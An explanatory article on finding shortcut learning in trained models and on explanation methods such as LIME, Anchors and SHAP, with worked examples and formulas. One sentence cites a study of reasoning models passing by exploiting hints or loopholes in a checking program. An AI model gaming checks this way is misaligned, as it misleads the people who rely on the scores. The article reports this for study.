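# Explaining, testing and debugging machine-learning models: methods from academic research

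## What counts as a bug in a trained model

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from written instructions. To build one that recognises ships, engineers collect photographs, label each one "ship" or "no ship", and run a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program mostly returns the right label. Debugging such a model means finding out why it returns a wrong label, or the right label for a bad reason, and removing the cause. Since about 2016, academic researchers have built tools to help with this. Some estimate which parts of an input, which internal features or which training examples produced an output. Others test the model from outside, one named behaviour at a time.

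### What training minimises and what held-out accuracy measures

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a review, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest probability is its prediction. A language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until a chatbot's answer is complete. In that narrow sense a language model is a classifier with a very long list of labels. But it is harder to debug, because a paragraph of advice doesn't have a single right version in the way that a photograph usually has one right label.

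The numbers that training adjusts are the model's weights. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding faults in text classifiers, writes the standard goal of training as

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ training inputs, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty that typically grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss as small as possible. The first and largest stage of training a language model uses the same formula, with the next word as the label. Later stages reward answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

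The formula has no term for how the model arrives at its answers. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) illustrates this with a model that sorts landbirds from waterbirds. The model receives pictures and labels but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird, so any rule that yields the labels satisfies the formula.

Engineers set part of the data aside before training to test how a model copes with new inputs. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on that part, and it's useful for exposing a model that has merely memorised its training photographs. But it estimates how well the model will do only on more data from the same source, a limit people tend to forget. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that held-out sets often contain the same biases as the training data, and that a single average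 reveals little about where a model fails. Engineers also use held-out scores to choose between candidate models during development, and Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a model with a bad rule can keep its high score throughout that selection.

### A watermark that passes for a ship

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 photographs, 500 of which show ships. One picture agency supplied most of the ship photographs, so 450 of them carry its watermark, and no other photograph has one. A model that detects only the watermark, and labels a photograph "ship" whenever the watermark is present, correctly classifies 450 of the ship photographs and all 500 of the others. Its accuracy is 95%, and it will score about the same on held-out photographs from the same source. On holiday snapshots without watermarks,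 half of which show ships, it outputs "no ship" every time, so its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as random guessing.

The link between watermark and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the collected data but not in the task itself. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a link. Researchers also call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to answer questions but was actually reading people's faces.

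A correlation in the data is a shortcut only if the model relies on it, and a model may ignore it. *UNMASK* defines suspect pairs from the data alone, as a label and an attribute where knowing the attribute changes the label's probability. In the ship collection, the probability of a ship is 50% overall, 100% given a watermark and about 9% without one. Ships and hulls would also form such a pair, so somebody still has to decide which attributes belong to the task.

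*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares a deep neural network with an older classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of an image. The comparison used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 images in which about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the corner. Both models scored well on the test set. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's "horse" score dropped sharply, while the network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The same data therefore produced a shortcut in one model but not the other, at least for horses.

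Steinmann and colleagues collect several explanations for why a model learns the watermark when the pictures also show hulls and masts. Training tends to favour whichever feature is easier to learn, and a fixed mark in a corner is easier than the shape of a ship seen from any angle. The spurious feature may also be less noisy. Large models can memorise the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong. A big network could learn the watermark rule, memorise the 50 unmarked ships, and reach a perfect training score without learning anything general about ships.

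More data from the same source won't distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut that fits the data equally well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) would all have solved both the training set and the held-out set, and only pictures that break the pattern can separate these rules. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, cites a more general result: two different causal accounts of the world can generate identical training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable later, so choosing between them requires information from outside the data.

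Whether a model's behaviour counts as a bug depends on a judgement about what the model is for, so "bug" is a less objective word than one might like. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it isn't causal, and *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and brightness at night. Both follow the moon and neither causes the other, but the link is stable enough to be useful. Similarly, waterbirds really do appear on water more often, and a model meant to classify habitats would be right to look at the background. Steinmann and colleagues call such links world-induced, and call links like the watermark, which come from the way someone gathered the data, sampling-induced. A better sample would remove the watermark problem but not the link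 between waterbirds and water.

Choosing between models by held-out accuracy can mean picking the one that does much worse on new data. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Its accuracy was 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on newly collected web pages about the same two subjects. It relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism group. A second version, from which the researchers had removed many such words by hand, scored lower on held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

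Watermarks are a realistic concern. For *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) stamped random Chinese characters onto 998 pictures from ImageNet, a collection used to train many popular image models, and ran 20 such models on the pictures with and without the stamp. Researchers already knew that the "carton" label reacted to these marks. The experiment found that other labels did too, including "monitor", "broom" and "safe", and that up to 285 of 1,000 labels were sensitive in one network. The measure records how consistently a label's score shifts, not how far, so a sensitive label doesn't necessarily change the model's prediction. But an earlier study cited in the paper found that transparent Chinese watermarks cut performance on ImageNet by 10.6% on average, which suggests that the shifts matter.

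Language models can also rely on sentence patterns instead of meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained the OLMo-2 models on facts in which each type of relation had its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, scored 0.94 when a fact came in its usual pattern and 0.40 when the same kind of fact came in a pattern from another subject. It still scored 0.93 when key words were replaced with their antonyms, which changes the meaning but keeps the pattern. In another example, a model answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The fall from 0.94 to 0.40 is better evidence, because the answer "France" could just reflect a strong association between Paris and France.

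For models that write out their reasoning before answering, *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts a model as taking a shortcut when its answer passes with a hint in the prompt or a loophole in the checking program, but fails once that hint or loophole is removed. The Ferrari test used the same logic.

### Three sources of bugs

A spurious correlation is only one way for a model to go wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, define a bug as contamination in training or prediction that makes a model give wrong outputs or learn associations that cause errors. The second half of the definition is important, because it makes the watermark model defective before it has met a single unmarked ship. They then divide bugs by where the defect enters:

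- **Training data.** The inputs carry a misleading signal, as with the watermark, or some of the labels are wrong. Training then works as designed on bad material.
- **The model.** The weights in use are not the weights that training produced. Their example is a coding error that resets part of a network to its random starting values.
- **The input at the time of use.** The weights are as training left them, but the new input comes from a different domain, or the software prepares it differently from the training inputs.

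All three could cause the same photograph to be mislabeled, but they need different repairs. Retraining on better data may fix the watermark model. If a coding error reset the weights, reloading the correct file is enough. A mismatch in how the input is prepared requires changing the preparation code, and perhaps nothing else.

A real bug can fit more than one category. Lapuschkin and colleagues found an example in the deep network that ignored the horse tag. The network accepted only square images, so software padded the edges, and in aeroplane pictures the padding mostly continued a plain blue sky. The network learned to treat the padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and a different padding method strongly changed its output. The defect came from the training data, but it would have looked like an input problem if someone had changed the preparation software.

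The scheme also covers only models that learn from labelled examples. A chatbot has other parts besides its model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which adds components such as content filters, web access and the software that lets a model plan and act. Any of these components may cause a wrong answer, so a definition of a bug for use today has to include defects in how people deploy a model.

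### Why ordinary debugging does not carry over

When a conventional program gives a wrong output, the programmer steps through the code, finds where a value first goes wrong, and changes that line. The watermark model has no faulty line to change, because its code correctly multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes them on. The rule "watermark means ship" exists only as a pattern across the weights, possibly millions of them.

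A second obstacle is the lack of a specification. Geirhos and colleagues observe that people mostly cannot write down the intended rule formally for complex problems, which is why they turned to machine learning. So even if testers could read the learned rule, they would have nothing to compare it with. They have to rely on a test oracle, meaning whatever decides if a given output passes or fails. The oracle can be a label, a simple rule, a person or another model, and any of these can also be wrong.

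Fixing one behaviour in a trained model can also disturb others, because retraining can change every weight. Software engineers can test and replace a component by itself, but Ribeiro and colleagues note in *Beyond Accuracy* that people rarely build modern language models one component at a time.

### The steps of debugging, and the tools for each

The work still divides into steps that a software engineer would recognise. On the ship model they would go roughly like this.

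1. **Detect** that something is wrong. Held-out accuracy won't show it. A behavioural test, which checks the model's outputs on chosen inputs without looking inside, would: feed in ships without watermarks and count the errors. Failure search serves the same step when nobody has guessed what to test. It looks for slices, groups of inputs with a shared property, on which the model does unusually badly. The 50 unmarked ships are such a slice, with an accuracy of zero that the 95% average hides.
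2. **Localise** the fault. Feature attribution gives each part of one input a score for its contribution to the output, and here it should light up the corner with the watermark. Other methods attribute the output to features inside the network, or to training examples, which might lead to the agency's 450 photographs.
3. **Establish the cause.** An attribution is a hypothesis, and it may lack faithfulness, that is, it may not match what the model computes. The remedy is to change the suspected factor, hold everything else fixed and run the case again. If the label changes when only the watermark has gone, the watermark was doing the work.
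4. **Repair** the data, the weights or the surrounding software. Here one could crop the watermarks out, or add them to photographs of every kind, and retrain.
5. **Check** that the failure has gone and that nothing else has broken. That takes fresh photographs from another source, along with cases the old model got right.

Alavi automates much of this in a loop. One program proposes edits that should not change the correct label, such as a new background, and a second rejects edits that damage the object itself. The loop measures how far each remaining edit moves the model's output compared with edits known to be harmless, retrains the model on edited pictures, and stops when no proposed edit has an unusually large effect. When AI models generated the edits from start to finish, the procedure beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks. It did better with exact edits, so the weakness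 is probably in how edits are proposed and vetted rather than in the rest of the loop.

The tools an investigator can use depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, which is all that most customers of a commercial model have, they can only submit inputs and read outputs. This is enough for behavioural tests and for LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by varying the input. White-box access includes the weights and the network's internal activity, which are needed for methods that trace an output back through the layers. Tracing a failure to training examples usually requires the training data as well, which companies seldom release. Many researchers, including Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also use "white-box model" to mean a model simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree, regardless of what access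 anyone has to it.

### A short chronology

Methods that trace an image classifier's output back to pixels date from between 2010 and 2015. In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, then at the University of Washington, published LIME, which works on any classifier. Three more methods followed in 2017: SHAP, which divides a prediction among its features by a rule from game theory; integrated gradients, which explains neural networks; and the use of influence functions to trace predictions to training examples. By 2018 Julius Adebayo and others were running sanity checks on the explanations themselves, and the bug categories of 2020 grew out of that work. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin moved from explaining predictions towards testing behaviour. They studied rewordings that cause a model to make mistakes in 2018 and logical consistency between answers in 2019. In 2020, with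 Tongshuang Wu, they released CheckList, a method for building suites of behavioural tests modelled on black-box testing in software engineering. Their complaint about held-out accuracy was much the same as in the newsgroup experiment. By 2025 and 2026 researchers were looking for shortcuts in the sentence patterns that language models pick up and in the reasoning they write out.

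## Explaining one prediction by changing its input: LIME and Anchors

An investigator with only black-box access to a model can learn a lot about a single prediction by changing the input and watching the output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) turns this into a procedure. It is "local" because each explanation describes the model near one input, and "model-agnostic" because it needs only outputs from the model. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that cite the original.

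### How LIME builds an explanation

Take a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and one review that it labels positive. LIME works in five steps.

1. Split the review into parts that a person can recognise, here its distinct words, and write it as a list of ones, where 1 means "present". For a photograph the parts are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. The model may use quite different features internally.
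2. Make variants by switching off parts at random. The standard code for text makes 5,000. For each one it draws a number of words to remove, picks that many, and deletes every occurrence of them. In a photograph, a flat colour covers the missing patches.
3. Run the model on every variant and record its probability for "positive".
4. Weight the variants by how close they are to the original. With the default text settings, a variant that has lost half its words counts about half as much as the full review, and one that has lost 90% counts about 2% as much.
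5. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f$ is the model, and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For linear explanations $\mathcal{L}$ is a weighted squared loss:

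$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros, and $z$ is the text or picture that it produces. $D$ is a distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as variants get further from the original. For text, $\Omega$ is zero if the explanation uses at most $K$ words and infinite otherwise, which makes $K$ a hard cap. Finding the best $K$ words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a kind of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients on those words alone.

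LIME recovers the right answer for very simple models. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that if a model only checks whether one word is present, then with enough variants LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. LIME's inventors also tested it on classifiers that used at most ten words per review, so they knew the correct words in advance. LIME found over 90% of them on average.

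The choice of parts limits what an explanation can contain. The LIME paper gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Every patch is sepia, so no set of present and absent patches will reveal the rule.

### What a linear explanation misses

If a review contains the phrase "not bad", keeping or deleting each of the two words gives four variants. The probabilities in the middle column are invented for illustration. The last column shows the best linear fit when all four variants have equal weight.

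| Words present | Model's probability of "positive" | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The fit includes a constant term, as in LIME's code. With equal weights, each word's coefficient is the average probability with the word minus the average without it. This gives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for "not" and 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 for "bad".

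Someone reading this explanation would conclude that "bad" doesn't matter. But deleting only "bad" lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4. The word adds 0.4 when "not" is present and subtracts 0.4 when it isn't. A linear model gives each word only one number, so the two effects cancel out. The fit is wrong by 0.2 on every row of the table, which is a warning sign. LIME can compute that error, and its inventors suggest showing it to the user.

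Changing the weights changes the answer. If the variant with neither word gets almost no weight, the coefficients move to 0.7 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad", which are exactly the drops from deleting each word alone. Both sets of numbers are correct fits. One averages over all the variants and the other describes single deletions, and a user who sees only a bar chart can't tell which they are looking at. (SHAP, a later method, keeps the present-or-absent parts but takes its weights from game theory.)

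### Anchors: rules with a stated reach

The same problem occurs with real sentences. A neural network rated "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gave "not" a positive score. A reader might wrongly assume that "not" also counts as positive in a review containing "not good", because the explanation doesn't indicate which other sentences it applies to.

Their answer was to replace the coefficients with an if-then rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a set of conditions that holds for the input and almost guarantees the prediction, whatever happens to the rest of the input. Here the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model predicts "positive". Two numbers describe such a rule $A$:

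$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(z) = f(x)}\big], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z)}\big[A(z)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the method draws variants. Among the variants that satisfy the rule, precision is the share that get the same prediction as the original. Coverage is the share of all variants that satisfy the rule. In the table above, "not" alone has a precision of 50%, because the model predicts "positive" for one of the two variants with that word and "negative" for the other. The same is true of "bad". Together the two words have a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25%.

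The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It can't compute a rule's precision exactly, so it estimates precision from samples and uses most of its queries on the rules that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the ten best candidates at each stage. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those it finds whose precision is very likely at least 95%. Each explanation in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

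Anchors can expose a model's faults. One model was shown a photograph of a dog and answered "dog" to the question "What animal is featured in this picture?" That seems fine, but the anchor was the single word "What", and the rest of the question had little effect on the answer for this photograph. The model also answered "dog" when the question was about a floor or about a toenail in a flowchart.

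The researchers also asked 26 students to predict a model's behaviour on new cases and let them answer "I don't know". On data about personal incomes, students who had seen one anchor were right every time they made a prediction, against 68% of the time for those who had seen one LIME explanation. However, they made predictions on only 43% of cases, against 89% for the LIME group. On data about people released from prison, both groups were right about 98% of the time. After a second explanation, LIME was slightly ahead on the income data (90% to 87%) and far behind on the prison data (73% to 96%). Anchors were better overall but not in every comparison, and much of the benefit probably came from people knowing when a rule didn't apply.

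Requiring high precision can greatly reduce an anchor's coverage. In simulations on three datasets, the average anchor covered between 1% and 29% of test cases, depending on the data and the model. Near a decision boundary, the rules become almost useless. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of his twelve recorded attributes. The researchers think LIME may be preferable in such cases, because its coefficients give some idea of which attributes push the prediction each way.

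### Choosing which predictions to show

Both methods explain one prediction, and a person who wants to judge a whole model may have time to read perhaps ten explanations. SP-LIME (the letters stand for "submodular pick") chooses which ten. It first runs LIME on every input in a collection and puts the results in a table $W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the absolute coefficient of word $j$ in the explanation of input $i$. A word's overall importance is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, so a word that affects many predictions scores highly. The value of showing a set $V$ of inputs is

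$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}_{[\exists\, i \in V:\ W_{ij} > 0]}\; I_j$$

SP-LIME counts each important word once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it, so it doesn't fill its list with posts whose explanations all rely on the same word. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the method repeatedly adds whichever input raises the total most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total. The method is harder to apply to images, because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, and the original paper left that problem open.

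### Experiments with people

The newsgroup classifiers from the previous section were a realistic test, because the original did better than the cleaned version on held-out posts but worse on new web pages. The researchers showed explanations of both classifiers' predictions to crowd workers who knew something about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. Each worker saw six posts, with six words highlighted for each classifier. Most workers identified the better classifier, and more did so when SP-LIME chose the posts than when they were chosen at random. A cruder method, which deletes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes, also worked here, though less well than LIME.

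Other crowd workers then repaired the worse classifier. Each looked at ten explanations and marked words that seemed irrelevant to the subject, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. Ten people did the first round. Five new people worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of those, so the third round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although no worker knew those pages existed. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier and removed about 200 words. This is good evidence that explanations can help with debugging, because the fault was real and the repair improved accuracy on data from another source.

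The best-known experiment in the paper used a deliberately bad classifier. The researchers trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

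This was an easy test, though. The researchers planted the fault, and it involved snow, which everyone can name and superpixels can show as a patch of the picture. Nearly half the students had thought of the snow without the explanations. The paper also doesn't describe a comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

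*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) summarises a less favourable result for LIME, from a study by Arora and colleagues. Participants edited hotel reviews to make BERT, a widely used language network, less confident in its label while keeping the meaning clear to human readers. LIME's explanations did not help them do this, but they did significantly better with the coefficients of a single linear model that imitated BERT across the whole dataset. Editing a review requires knowing how the model will respond to different words, and LIME only tests the effect of deleting words already in the review.

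### Repeated runs can disagree

LIME draws its variants at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients converge as the number of variants grows, but the number their proof requires rises steeply for longer texts and narrower kernels. Even after converging, the coefficients depend on the kernel width, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one review, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a narrow width and a positive one at the default.

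For images, LIME's explanations also depend on how the software divides the picture. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort scanned documents into 16 categories and ran LIME repeatedly on invoices, budgets and forms. They scored how well the runs agreed on the ranking of the parts, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was 0.43 with quickshift, LIME's default superpixel method, and 0.98 with a plain grid of 4×4 tiles, probably in part because 16 tiles need only 16 coefficients, which are easy to estimate. When they combined boxes around the text with finer and finer grids, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.62.

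Agreement between runs doesn't make an explanation accurate. Even with the 4×4 grid, the linear model accounted for only about half the variation in the network's output. But when the parts followed the layout of the page, LIME showed that the network was relying on identification codes printed on the documents, a shortcut that superpixels often obscured. Researchers already knew that this collection had the problem, but it wasn't put there deliberately, as the snow was.

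### Unnatural variants

Deleting words from "The movie was bad" can leave "movie bad". The model learned from ordinary sentences, so its output on a fragment like this may reveal little about how it handles real reviews. Tabular data has a similar problem. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME's usual sampling ignores dependencies between features, so an altered input might describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

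Anchors has the same problem, because it measures a rule's precision on variants of the input. The 2018 paper describes replacing words with similar ones of the same grammatical type, but *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) reports that the released code, by default, replaces each word outside the rule with the token "UNK" half the time. For one restaurant review, Anchors returned the rule "great, not, bad, fine" with a precision of 97%. That figure was measured on copies of the review with many words replaced by "UNK", and the rule's precision on real reviews containing those four words could be quite different.

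When LIME covers part of a photograph, the network can still recognise the hidden object if the fill colour is close to the original, and the outline of the patch may also be enough. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, used LIME on a picture that a network had labelled "band-aid". They tried eight ways of choosing the fill colour, and LIME never ranked the band-aid as the most important patch. When they instead used a second network to paint plausible background over the missing patches, the band-aid ranked first. They had to extend each patch by a few pixels so that the second network could not rebuild the object from traces left at its edges. On 100 images, this method did somewhat better than LIME on a measure of explanation quality, but it took almost three times as long and repeated runs agreed slightly less.

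*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to text. It keeps LIME's list of ones and zeros but has a large language model fill the gaps, leaving the retained words unchanged. Each list produces exactly one fluent text. This avoids a weakness of free paraphrasing, which changes wording, syntax and tone all at once, so nobody can tell which change affected the output. The method uses only 20 variants per explanation. It instructs the language model to preserve the predicted label in half of them and to push towards a different label in the other half.

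The researchers compared several methods on 150 short texts in which people had marked the words that justified the label. They scored each method by how often it ranked a marked word above an unmarked one, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. LIME-LLM scored 0.68 on film reviews, 0.63 on hateful posts and 0.60 on ungrammatical sentences, while LIME scored 0.51, 0.34 and 0.26. The researchers attribute LIME's low scores to broken text that carries no signal, but a lack of signal should produce scores around 0.5, so something else must have pushed the marked words down the ranking.

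A bigger problem for debugging is that this test used only texts the model had classified correctly and treated human judgement as the right answer, whereas bugs often occur where the model and people disagree. If a model relies on "Posting" to detect atheism, a faithful explanation should highlight "Posting", but it would get a lower score on this test for doing so. LIME-LLM could also be biased towards sensible-looking explanations, because it tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the language model that fills the gaps has its own learned associations between words and positive reviews. Fluent variants are probably still an improvement on broken ones.

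## Dividing a prediction among its features: Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's users must choose how much weight to give each altered input, and different weights produce different explanations. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its weights from a problem in game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn a payoff together should divide it, given what each smaller group could have earned. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

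### A fair division

Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a score of 60, based on two features, A and B. With neither feature known, the score is 10, the average over all applicants. With only A known, it is 30, and with only B known, it is 20. Together the features raise the score by 50.

A's contribution depends on the order in which the features are added. A adds 20 if it comes first (from 10 to 30) and 40 if it comes after B (from 20 to 60). Its Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 30. B adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes after A, so its Shapley value is 20, and the two values sum to 50. If the features didn't interact, A would add 20 and B would add 10. The other 20 comes from having both, and the Shapley values split it equally between them.

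With more features there are more orders to average over. The general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a group that doesn't include feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in the output when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

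Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, single out this division by three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** The starting value and the scores add up to the model's output for this input.
- **Missingness.** A part that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score doesn't fall.

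They proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three, among explanations of the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing methods produce explanations of this form. They include LIME, two methods that trace an output back through a neural network (DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation), and three earlier uses of Shapley values. It follows that LIME, whose usual weights don't yield Shapley values, must sometimes violate local accuracy or consistency.

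In the "not bad" example from the previous section, the Shapley values are 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad", the same as LIME's equally weighted coefficients. Adding them to the starting value of 0.5 gives the model's exact output of 0.8, whereas LIME's fit gave 0.6. But "bad" still appears not to matter, because its two opposite effects cancel out here too.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every subset of the features. That is about a million subsets for 20 features and a billion for 30, so software usually estimates the Shapley values.

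KernelSHAP does this for any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs. It follows LIME's procedure but drops the penalty for complexity and replaces the weights with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ is the number present. The weight is infinite for the complete input and the empty one, which forces the fit to match the model exactly at both ends. In between, it is highest for variants with very few features or nearly all of them. With ten features, a variant that keeps one or nine counts 70 times as much as a variant that keeps five. This makes some intuitive sense, because a feature on its own shows what it does first, and a variant that lacks only that feature shows what it does last. LIME's weights favour only the variants close to the original.

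The choice of weights can change the conclusion. In an earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) explained a decision tree with ten features and found that LIME's standard weights reversed the direction of some effects. They also found that, for the same number of calls to the model, regression gave much more accurate estimates than averaging over a random sample of orders.

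The estimates can still be poor. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) calculated exact Shapley values for classifiers with true-or-false features and found that the SHAP software almost never ranked the features in the same order as the exact values did. The exact values assume that all inputs are equally likely, so some of the mismatch may come from different assumptions about the data.

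Lundberg, Erion and Lee released TreeSHAP in 2018 for models built from decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests to an input and returns the number stored at the leaf it reaches. If a test uses an unknown feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. If 300 examples reached a leaf with the value 0.2 and 100 reached a leaf with 0.6, the result is 0.3. Training already produced these counts, so TreeSHAP doesn't have to sample altered inputs. It also handles all the subsets of features together as it moves down the tree, so its running time depends on the size of the tree and doesn't double with every added feature.

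### What "absent" means

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so calculating $v(S)$ requires deciding how to fill in the features outside $S$. The uniqueness proof shows how to divide the payoffs once $v$ is fixed, so it doesn't help with that decision.

There are two main ways to fill in the absent features. One is to fill them in independently, drawing values from the data regardless of the known features. The other is to condition on the known features, averaging only over values that tend to occur alongside them. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditioning, but KernelSHAP fills in absent features independently because that is easier. Sarpong and Commey point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that the two methods agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

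The difference is easiest to see in an extreme case, adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). A model outputs $x_1$. A second feature, $x_2$, always equals $x_1$ in the data, but the model never uses it. Both features average 0, and both equal 1 for the input being explained.

| | Fill in independently | Condition on known features |
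|---|---|---|
| Output with neither known | 0 | 0 |
| Output with $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with $x_2$ known | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for $x_1$** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Credit for $x_2$** | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the third row differs. Under conditioning, anyone who knows that $x_2$ is 1 also knows that $x_1$ is 1, and can therefore predict the output. Janzing and colleagues consider conditioning a mistake. They argue that explaining a model means asking what happens when someone sets its inputs by hand, and setting $x_2$ by hand does not change $x_1$. They warned against trying to improve SHAP by conditioning more accurately.

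Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice depends on the application. Filling in features independently is "true to the model" because it shows which inputs the model uses. Conditioning is "true to the data" because it shows which features carry information about the output, even if the model doesn't use them.

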